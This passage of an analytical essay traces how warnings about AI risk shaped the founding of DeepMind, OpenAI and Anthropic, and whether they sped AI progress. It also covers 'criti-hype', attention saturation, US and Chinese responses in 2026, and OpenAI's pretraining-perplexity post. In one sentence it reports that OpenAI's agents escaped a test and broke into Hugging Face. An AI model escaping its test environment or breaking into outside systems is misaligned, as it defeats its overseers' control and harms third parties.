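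Altman later gave Yudkowsky much more credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is the person best placed to know, but he wrote this in public, almost eight years afterwards, about one of his company's fiercest critics, and he may have enjoyed the irony. In the emails of May and June 2015, he mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky.

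#### What persuaded Musk

Musk also read Bostrom. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that both he and Altman met Bostrom at least once that year. The book cannot have started Musk's interest, because it came out in July 2014 and he had made his offer for DeepMind early that year, supposedly to safeguard the company for humanity. Bostrom may have strengthened a fear that Musk already had, or given him better arguments for it.

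At the trial in April 2026, Musk gave another explanation. He testified that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports the exchange more fully. Musk said that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that it would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he then wondered what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

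The dates do not fit this story well. Musk dated the quarrel to 2015, and The New York Times placed it at his 44th birthday party that July, after he had already agreed to Altman's plan. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013, which is early enough to have influenced the decision but leaves a two-year gap before the company was founded. The two men may well have argued more than once.

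Musk's preference for a nonprofit also appears firmer in his testimony than in what he wrote at the time. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company. OpenAI published that email to support its side of the dispute, and each party had an interest in its version of the founding. The trial did not settle which version was right, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

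Documents from the time support some of Musk's testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence, submitted before the trial, that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook would. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote this long before the trial, so he was not trying to persuade a jury. The emails support the claim that fear of Google's AI motivated him, even if a single insult did not.

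Mallaby describes another way concern about safety helped a competitor. DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at Musk's company SpaceX and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. According to Mallaby, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped that one team of elite scientists would build powerful AI in seclusion, which many people worried about AI then considered the safest approach.

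#### Money and staff

Musk's promise of money mattered more to OpenAI than the money he gave. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide. In February 2016, according to the list of trial documents kept by Tech Emails, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* that Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

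By OpenAI's account, Musk gave less than a third of the nonprofit's total donations, although Ortutay describes the early OpenAI as "primarily funded by Musk". The company has said that it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that made large grants to reduce AI risk, gave $30 million over three years, starting in 2017. Its money therefore cannot have helped to start OpenAI, though it may have helped to keep it going.

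Commercial support was also available early. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing worth $60 million at list prices for $10 million, a discount nominally larger than everything Musk gave. Microsoft wanted publicity and product feedback in return, and Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous. He testified that his personal connections to the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia were essential to obtaining computing power. Still, Microsoft would presumably have been interested in a company with OpenAI's researchers even if its founders had not worried that AI could cause human extinction.

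Those researchers were expensive, and the sense of mission seems to have helped OpenAI compete for them. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's package for the founding team was $275,000 a year and a small stake in Y Combinator. On the day of the launch, Altman expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers. He told Musk that the staff were saying DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

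It isn't clear how much of that mission came from writing about extinction. Brockman wanted to present OpenAI as a neutral group that would collaborate widely, and many researchers may simply have liked the idea of publishing freely outside a large corporation. Risk writers were among the early critics of this openness. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup". The founders were willing to take this literature's advice about what to publish, though they apparently didn't let it decide whether they should build AI.

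### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. All four channels are present in this case, and the founders were themselves part of the community that worried about AI risk. Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research questions, and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

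Amodei and his colleagues had already affected the pace of AI before they left OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-2 partly because Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people. He then argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a project using a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Concern about safety thus gave an existing company a reason to move faster, an effect that would be missed by looking only at why laboratories were founded.

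The departure had several causes. Hao accepts that the group disagreed with Altman about safety, but she also describes a power struggle and accusations that he had manipulated colleagues. One person who left with Amodei told her "we're on a clock", and the urgency came from the group's own research, which showed that the cost of competing would keep rising.

Funders worried about AI risk were much more important to Anthropic than they had been to DeepMind or OpenAI. Tallinn led its first round of $124 million in May 2021, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a prominent donor to such causes, led a round of $580 million in April 2022. Not all the money came from people with these concerns, since the first round also included Eric Schmidt, a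 former chief executive of Google. These two rounds funded the company's first years, before Amazon invested $8 billion, and covered the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022.

Many people in the same community recommended Anthropic to engineers, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has continued to do so. Anthropic may therefore be the clearest case of a laboratory getting money and staff on terms that a purely commercial start-up would have struggled to get. It also depended on OpenAI, where its founders had learned to build large models and had come to object to their employer.

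The evidence on each channel differs a good deal between the companies:

| Channel | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading founders | Weak, since the plan came first | Strong for Altman, moderate for Musk | Strong, mixed with a struggle for control |
| Introductions to funders | Strong | Weak, since Altman could write to Musk himself | Moderate, through a shared community |
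| Money | Strong for Thiel, weak for Tallinn | Moderate | Strong for the first two rounds |
| Staff | Little evidence | Moderate | Strong |

Altman could have worried about Google in 2015 even if DeepMind had never existed, because Google had started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. This weakens the case that the three foundings form one chain, in which Yudkowsky's introduction led to DeepMind, fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and discontent at OpenAI led to Anthropic.

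### How much sooner AI arrived

Habryka has argued that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, played a substantial role in founding all three companies and had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he is uncertain about this. Asked whether he meant an acceleration of more than a decade, he called that "quite extreme" and gave it a probability of perhaps 3%. Another participant estimated about five years. A further reply defended a limit of roughly that size, arguing that computing keeps getting cheaper, so somebody would have tried today's methods within a decade anyway.

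Other people familiar with the history think the effect was much smaller. One reply to a later essay by the researcher David Manheim suggested that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would have been six months to a year behind ours in AI by 2025, with different people leading different companies and thinking less about catastrophe. On this view, the idea of thinking machines was already widely known. Philosophy students met it in introductory courses, millions of people had watched the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were publishing predictions of when computers would match the human brain. Yudkowsky brought founders and funders together, but many other people were pursuing similar opportunities.

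The backgrounds of the scientists involved partly support this. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Sutskever would almost certainly have worked on neural networks even if they had never read about extinction risk. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

Funding for very large models was different, because someone had to approve it before the results were known. Hao's reporting is the best evidence for a large effect. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged colleagues to pool their computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Researchers at Facebook asked their leaders for similar resources and did not get them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology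 without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else was willing to spend without reservation on scaling before ChatGPT.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and in April 2022 it described PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Both came before ChatGPT but after GPT-3, so Google may have been following OpenAI's lead. Google was about two years behind at most in training such models, and rather slower to turn them into products. We can't tell from these models what Google would have done if OpenAI had not gone first.

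#### An earlier start and an earlier finish

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish when serious work began from when it succeeds. One of Habryka's respondents supposed that the risk community had given the field a ten-year head start, and still expected a world without that head start to reach human-level AI less than four years after ours. Demand from video games would have kept driving improvements in the relevant chips, so whoever finally tried large models would have found them cheap to train and could have made the easy discoveries quickly.

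To illustrate with invented dates, suppose serious work began in 2010 and produced dangerous systems in 2030. If it had instead begun in 2020 and produced them in 2034, the world would have had four more years before they arrived, but only 14 years, not 20, to study their predecessors. The later start is better if safety research could have made progress through theory, without advanced models to work on, but the earlier start might be better if researchers learn mainly from real systems.

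Manheim explores the second possibility in a story where Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Language models appear in 2021 as an obscure product of cloud-computing companies, which see them as clever text parrots and spend little on making them behave well. Models the size of GPT-4 arrive in 2026, three years later than in our world, but cost only a few million dollars to train instead of $100 million or more, and investment then rises steeply. By 2028 this world has automated much of its economy with systems that hardly anyone considers dangerous, and its AI progress has almost caught up with the faster forecasts for ours.

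Manheim says that none of this is evidence. He is trying to show that a world without the warnings would not simply have had the same safety research and more time to do it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, has made a related argument about a "hardware overhang", a stock of cheap computing that allows sudden progress once somebody decides to use it. In hindsight, he thinks the danger was real, and he guesses that reducing it did more good than all the additional work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

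One good objection to this is that a world with less AI would also have had fewer chips available for later AI development, because large AI models create demand for chips and chipmakers respond by building factories. Manheim partly avoids the problem by having the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, license its technology to others during the pandemic, but the rapid catch-up in his story depends heavily on this invented detail. He also points out elsewhere that solar power languished for a couple of decades when there was little excitement about it, which if anything suggests that a quiet period in AI could have lasted well beyond 2028.

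His claim about carelessness seems more plausible, but it is easy to overstate, because companies would have had ordinary commercial reasons to stop their products from insulting customers or helping criminals. Microsoft hurriedly restrained its Bing chatbot in 2023 after its behaviour disturbed users. Less work would probably have gone into dangers that no customer had noticed yet. The same writing that helped to start the companies also produced most of the early research on those dangers. One participant in the Habryka discussion would not trade LessWrong's whole history, including its account of the alignment problem, for five years of delay.

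An acceleration of one to five years seems most consistent with the record. If it was less than a year, other people would have had to make a very expensive bet almost immediately, and Hao found that several powerful organizations declined to. If it was much more than five, everyone would have had to ignore computing even as it kept getting cheaper. All of these figures are guesses by people who know the history well, several of whom were close enough to it to have strong feelings about the answer.

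#### Evidence that could narrow the range

The most useful documents would be internal budgets at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu from 2017 to 2020. If they showed that one of these companies had approved a language model on the scale of GPT-3 before seeing any of OpenAI's results, the estimate of six to twelve months would be much more plausible. A series of rejected proposals would support Habryka's view. A rejection from 2021 is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had already taken the lead by then.

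Judging how much Yudkowsky's introduction mattered to DeepMind requires knowing who else considered investing in 2010 and why they declined. The introduction would matter much less if an ordinary venture capitalist had made an offer that the founders did not take. Letters or business plans written before the founders encountered the risk literature would help to show whether reading work such as Bostrom's led them to change careers, or whether they already planned to build general AI and later used the language of safety to raise money.

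Testing Manheim's predictions about speed and care requires other evidence. Economists could estimate how much of the growth in chip production since 2015 was due to demand from AI companies. If the share was large, the cheap and sudden catch-up he predicts becomes unlikely. Comparing safety spending at companies whose founders feared AI with spending at companies whose founders did not would be a rough test of his claim about carelessness. All of these companies have hired from the same pool of researchers and read the same warnings, so even those whose founders did not fear AI are a poor substitute for a world without those warnings.

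### Danger as an advertisement to investors

A separate accusation is that talk of danger attracts investment, because a company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily capable. This could be true even if Yudkowsky never persuaded any founder and every warning was sincere.

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called part of this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He had in mind critics who accept a company's most extravagant claims and present them as dangers. If an advertising firm boasts that it can control what people want, for example, they warn about that control without asking whether the firm has it. Vinsel worried mainly that this distracts people from real, more ordinary problems. He did not measure its effect on investors.

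Later writers applied the idea to AI companies. In a Los Angeles Times column in March 2023, Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI's apocalyptic warnings worked as marketing, because a business that believes a technology is about to transform everything will not want to be left without it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance share the same inflated view of what AI can do. AI systems have since done many of the things that sceptics considered hype, which weakens this argument more than Merchant's, because an accurate warning can still work as marketing.

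Nobody appears to have published data that isolate the effect of such warnings on investment. The founding histories offer some evidence, but they involve two kinds of funder who should be considered separately. Tallinn, Moskovitz and, at least in 2015, Musk provided money because they wanted to reduce a danger, and the link between warnings and their funding is well documented. The accusation that warnings serve as advertising concerns funders who want a return, and there is little evidence that warnings influenced them.

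The available evidence suggests that investors respond to more direct signs of capability. Thiel's stated reasons for investing in DeepMind and later stopping concerned how contrarian and how expensive it was. In 2019 Bill Gates was the holdout among those at Microsoft considering an investment in OpenAI. According to Hao, he was unimpressed by its robot hand and its video-game player, and wanted a model that could digest books and help with research. OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle that April to show him an improved GPT-2 that could do a little of this, and he dropped his opposition. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. OpenAI had publicly described GPT-2 as potentially dangerous two months before the demonstration, which may have influenced him indirectly, but the demonstration itself, as Hao describes it, is a simpler explanation.

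Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, also said directly that the company would build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would need $1 billion over 18 months to do it. Investors who can read that have little need to infer how powerful AI is from a warning about its risks. The inference probably matters more for people without access to demonstrations or technical documents, such as small shareholders, journalists and the boards of companies deciding whether to buy AI.

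The private emails count against the most cynical version of the theory, that founders invented the danger to sell the product, because Altman and Musk discussed the danger with each other before there was a company to promote. However, in December 2015 Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and the announcement they were drafting promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole. This is good evidence that they used the mission to advertise, but the audience was researchers, and the announcement's opening emphasized benefit and freedom from financial pressure more than catastrophe.

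Share prices are difficult to use as a test of the theory. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Nvidia's market value briefly passed $1 trillion the same day, but a much better explanation is the unexpectedly high sales forecast it had issued six days earlier. Most AI developers were privately owned at the time, and their valuations changed only when they raised money, so the companies that mattered most had no daily share prices.

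Warnings may also put investors off, because a product that could cause a catastrophe may attract regulation, lawsuits and delays, all of which reduce expected profits. A randomized experiment could measure the net effect. Researchers could give professional investors the same evidence about a fictional company's technology, add a credible warning of danger to half the copies, and ask how much each investor would put in. A third version, with an equally bold claim about benefits, would show whether a warning has any effect beyond that of a bold claim. To test whether investors infer from a warning that the technology is powerful, the experiment would also have to vary how much technical evidence they received, since a warning should matter most to those with little other evidence.

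## Whether more attention still matters when AI is already a top priority

In 2010, an introduction to one investor could help decide whether an AI company got started. The saturation argument is that by late 2026 the sums involved were so large that a single warning was unlikely to make much difference. An idea has reached *saturation* when nearly everyone who could act on it already knows about it and is considering it.

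The argument starts from the fact that governments, investors and firms already know AI could be enormously powerful and have decided to spend heavily on it. They are limited by shortages of chips, electricity and skilled staff, which a warning does nothing to relieve. One more warning therefore changes little of what they do, while voters, hospitals and legislators may still learn something from it. The conclusion is that any case for silence that existed in 2010 no longer holds. In the break-even model, this amounts to assuming that u is close to 0 and m is close to 1.

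Spending figures support the view that AI is already a top priority. Five large technology companies put more than $1 trillion into AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026, according to *“AI毁灭人类”警报拉响，OpenAI、Anthropic前研究员离职发声* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. That is roughly $1.4 billion a day, so the $124 million that got Anthropic started in 2021 would cover about two hours of this spending. Governments also treat AI as a priority. President Trump told Americans that many consider it bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he discussed it with Xi Jinping at two meetings in two months. There are already many warnings too. A 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai opens by listing government initiatives, open letters, scientists' statements and global appeals.

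This argument is convincing when someone publicizes only the general claim that AI matters. But it also weakens the case for speaking, because repeating what everyone already knows does not help defenders either.

Events in September 2026 suggest that people can still respond strongly to a familiar warning. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Nine days later his post had 170 million views, according to *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* ("Pulling the Plug Won't Help") (笛苇, 2026). By then Dario Amodei had called for slower growth in AI capabilities for the first time, and Altman and Musk had publicly backed slowing down. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians calling for new safety rules.

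Yudkowsky had been making the same basic claim for two decades, and the company leaders had known it for years. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause of what followed. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the website Hugging Face, and Amodei attributed his change of position to the previous few months as a whole. Still, the resignation revealed little new technical information and drew enormous attention, most of it apparently favouring restraint.

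### AI in general and particular capabilities

An audience may already be familiar with a broad claim and still have a lot to learn from a narrower one. Since Good's 1965 essay, for example, people have discussed automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

Leading Chinese companies clearly know about AI self-improvement. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. Chinese readers outside the industry could also read about it in an August opinion column on the web portal Sina. The column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research"; 余, 2026), summarized the American report *Situational Awareness*, including its forecast that automated researchers might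 compress ten years of progress into one.

According to jacquesthibs, these companies seem to have accepted the prospect of human-level AI but not of superintelligence, though this could change quickly. If so, telling them that AI can do AI research would have almost no effect, but persuading them that this research would lead to superintelligence could have a large one.

Performance figures are even more specific. OpenAI has reported that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A laboratory that has spent a year trying to automate research can compare these figures with its own results and learn whether it is behind. It may also conclude that a disappointing project is worth trying again.

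Experts can also know the subject well without believing its most important claims. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarizes an article in which the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that current models can still do only explicit, highly repetitive tasks. AI was producing original mathematics by then, so his view was out of date. An official who agreed with him would pay little attention to another general warning, but might change plans after seeing good evidence of what the systems can do.

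### Laboratories, states, smaller firms and small groups

The trillion dollars came from five companies, so it is evidence about only a small part of the possible audience. Leading laboratories follow one another's releases closely and hire one another's staff. They have probably already heard nearly every general claim about AI, and the information they still value is news about a rival's results, methods and schedule.

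States are harder to judge because a president can be aware of AI without anyone in a ministry having studied a particular capability. A defence official may know that AI finds software flaws but never have considered how automated research would change the military balance. Most governments cannot afford to train a leading model. News that such models are becoming much more powerful might lead them to buy access, seek an alliance or steal a model.

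Smaller firms cannot afford a $10 billion training run, so they cannot act on the news that one works. But if they hear that a cheap adjustment to a freely available model gives it a dangerous skill, they can make that adjustment themselves, and they are less likely than OpenAI or Google to have already discovered it. The cheaper a method is, the more people could use it, and the harder it is to tell from the largest companies' spending how many people already know about it.

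These figures apply even less to small groups that want to cause harm. CrowdStrike's data suggest that professional hackers notice published exploit code within days, so more publicity may add little to the attention they already pay to new software flaws. There is no comparable evidence for people interested in biological weapons. A group like al-Qaeda in 1999 could use a statement that an ordinary chatbot helps with one difficult step in making a weapon, but not a forecast about superintelligence.

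### Awareness and urgency

People who know about a possibility often do not fund it, as Google's delay over Jeff Dean's giant model showed. Google clearly knew about large language models in 2021, but ChatGPT still made it move faster. However, a rival's successful product is a much stronger stimulus than a warning.

The same gap exists for safety. Altman wrote about the dangers of AI in 2015, then spent a decade building it. In September 2026 he told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that he could pause training if necessary. Over those eleven years he became more willing to talk about slowing down, though his awareness of the dangers had hardly changed.

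When budgets are large, a small change in urgency also moves more money. Suppose a warning leads the five companies to raise their AI spending by half a percent. On about $500 billion a year, that is $2.5 billion, or 20 times Anthropic's first funding round. The extra money would buy less progress than it would have in 2021, because companies are bidding against each other for scarce chips and electricity. But even a publisher who has shown that an audience is already aware still has to ask whether that audience could do more.

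Attention can still matter by redirecting resources, even when the total does not change. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips must divide them among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. If a convincing report showed that one line of research had started to work, the laboratory could move a tenth of its chips to that research within weeks, without any new investment that outsiders would notice.

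### How states have responded to warnings about superintelligence

In autumn 2026, the American government combined racing with some restraint, and the goal of racing was better defined. On 26 September, with Coxon's warning still in the news, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears of AI to other "hoaxes" and said those who wanted to slow down would stop American progress while the country was leading China "by a lot".

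Three days later he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The same day, according to ChinaTechNews, the White House secured a voluntary safety commitment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

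The choice of leaders fits both aims. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names them as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). But he did not say what powers it would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026).

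The warnings probably didn't make Trump want to race, since he already wanted to lead. They may have persuaded him that AI needed a task force and a grander name. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes that the announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, who had many interests besides safety.

In China, one official publication can be traced directly to a foreign warning. After an international open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a People's Daily commentator responded by interviewing Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in February, which concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" for safety. Zeng also said that countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent reckless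 development. That principle is reasonable, and it also suited China because its companies were behind America's.

The most prominent Chinese case came in mid-November, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI governance warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. It is good evidence that the idea has reached senior people in the Party, but gives little indication of what they will do with it.

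*AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026), written two months earlier, describes the Chinese approach as top leaders noting American warnings while companies pragmatically ship products. The *Qiushi* essay is a more serious acknowledgment of those warnings, but Zhipu's plan for a self-training model suggests that companies are still shipping.

Talks between the United States and China moved only a little towards restraint. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). On 26 September the governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue. That same day Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" AI efforts with China, because a country in the lead should not open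 up its technology. After he and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account of the meeting added few details.

In none of these cases is a government known to have started a new programme because someone warned it about superintelligence. That is mildly reassuring, but the record is biased because governments announce dialogues and safety commitments while hiding weapons programmes. American analysts did not know the extent of al-Qaeda's biological work until they captured its documents, and a Chinese or American decision to accelerate a secret project in response to a warning would probably stay hidden for longer.

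### Race rhetoric

A warning that AI is dangerous and a warning that a rival is about to obtain it can have very different effects. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by making it harder for countries to discuss risks openly and cooperate. It could also help start one, in which competitors would neglect safety and governance and might come into conflict. They suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead.

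In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, did nearly the opposite. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence first. Many of the physicists behind the original Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany turned out not to be close to building one.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was then racing for superintelligence. Its policies put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy, and he feared that American claims about a race would become self-fulfilling. By late 2026 Chinese companies were openly pursuing self-improving AI. American claims may have helped cause this, but American models had by then become so capable that Chinese companies had good reason to imitate them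 whatever anyone in Washington said.

A warning about AI can give even people who oppose racing a reason to move quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. In the same passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, he called racing forward at all costs absurd. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A government could cite his argument for training quickly and ignore these reservations.

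Leaders' existing attention to AI does little to reduce the risk of publicizing which country is ahead. Trump already knew about AI in September 2026, yet he used America's lead as a reason to refuse both to slow down and to cooperate. Someone who wants restraint should therefore avoid ranking countries unless the warning requires it. If it does, the estimate should be accurate and include what the rival is not known to be doing. Silence about rivals also has drawbacks, since governments can hardly negotiate limits without discussing which capabilities each country has. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* regard distrust as the main obstacle to dealing with the danger, and exaggeration in either direction would increase that distrust.

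### OpenAI's post on faster progress

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, provides an unusually clear test of the saturation argument. It released the company's record of loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and proposed using that record to set common limits on AI development. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

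Researchers measure the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of one), then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

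The post connected these scores to abilities. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that transformative skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that another jump might come between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki also thought a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

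Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate of progress and less than five months at the new one.

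Every AI company already knew about pretraining, but they probably didn't all know how well it was working. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most progress in that period came from later stages of training. A company that had shifted its effort to those stages could learn from the graph that its largest competitor had found a way to get gains from pretraining again. Raschka called the graph the first such information from a closed laboratory and expected big companies to keep investing in pretraining.

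OpenAI also left out some of what a competitor would most want. Raschka would have liked to see the same graph plotted against the amount of computation used. That would help distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to larger training runs, which a rival needs to know when deciding what to copy. Without that graph, the post mostly shows that such an acceleration is possible and how powerful it is. The post may still interest a spy, because a sevenfold acceleration suggests that OpenAI has methods worth stealing.

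The first reactions were mixed. On 23 November the Deccan Chronicle led with the proposal for restraint in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Huxiu wrote in its headline that day that humanity had little time left and that AI might speed up like an "avalanche" in 2027. Its article covered the proposed limits and noted that they would be difficult to put into practice. News editors choose which part of a post most people see, and a dramatic forecast fits into a headline more easily than a technical proposal.

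Specialists responded to the proposal quickly. Within ten days, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had supported it while pointing out how companies might manipulate the measure. The paper also warned that companies would keep discovering better methods under a limit, and that someone could leak or steal the unused discoveries. By 6 December Anthropic had shared its own measurements, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also objected that limiting pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

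On this evidence, publication was probably right. A common limit requires laboratories to compare their progress, the closest competitors had their own measurements, and outside experts could improve the proposal only after seeing it. Any harm would come from second-tier companies and states that now put more into pretraining, and two weeks is far too short to see that. The acceleration itself is also in some doubt, because the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. If Ord is right, the post will have drawn competitors' attention to a smaller speed-up than the graph suggested.

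### A checklist for judging saturation

Anyone relying on the saturation argument should apply it to one audience and one point at a time. If the answer to any of these questions is no, that is a reason to think more attention could still matter for that audience.

1. **Does the audience already know the exact point?** Write it as a single sentence that someone could act on. "AI is powerful" is too vague to test, while "pretraining has started to improve seven times faster" is not.
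2. **Do the people who control the budget know it?** A company's researchers may have understood an idea for years before its board hears of it.
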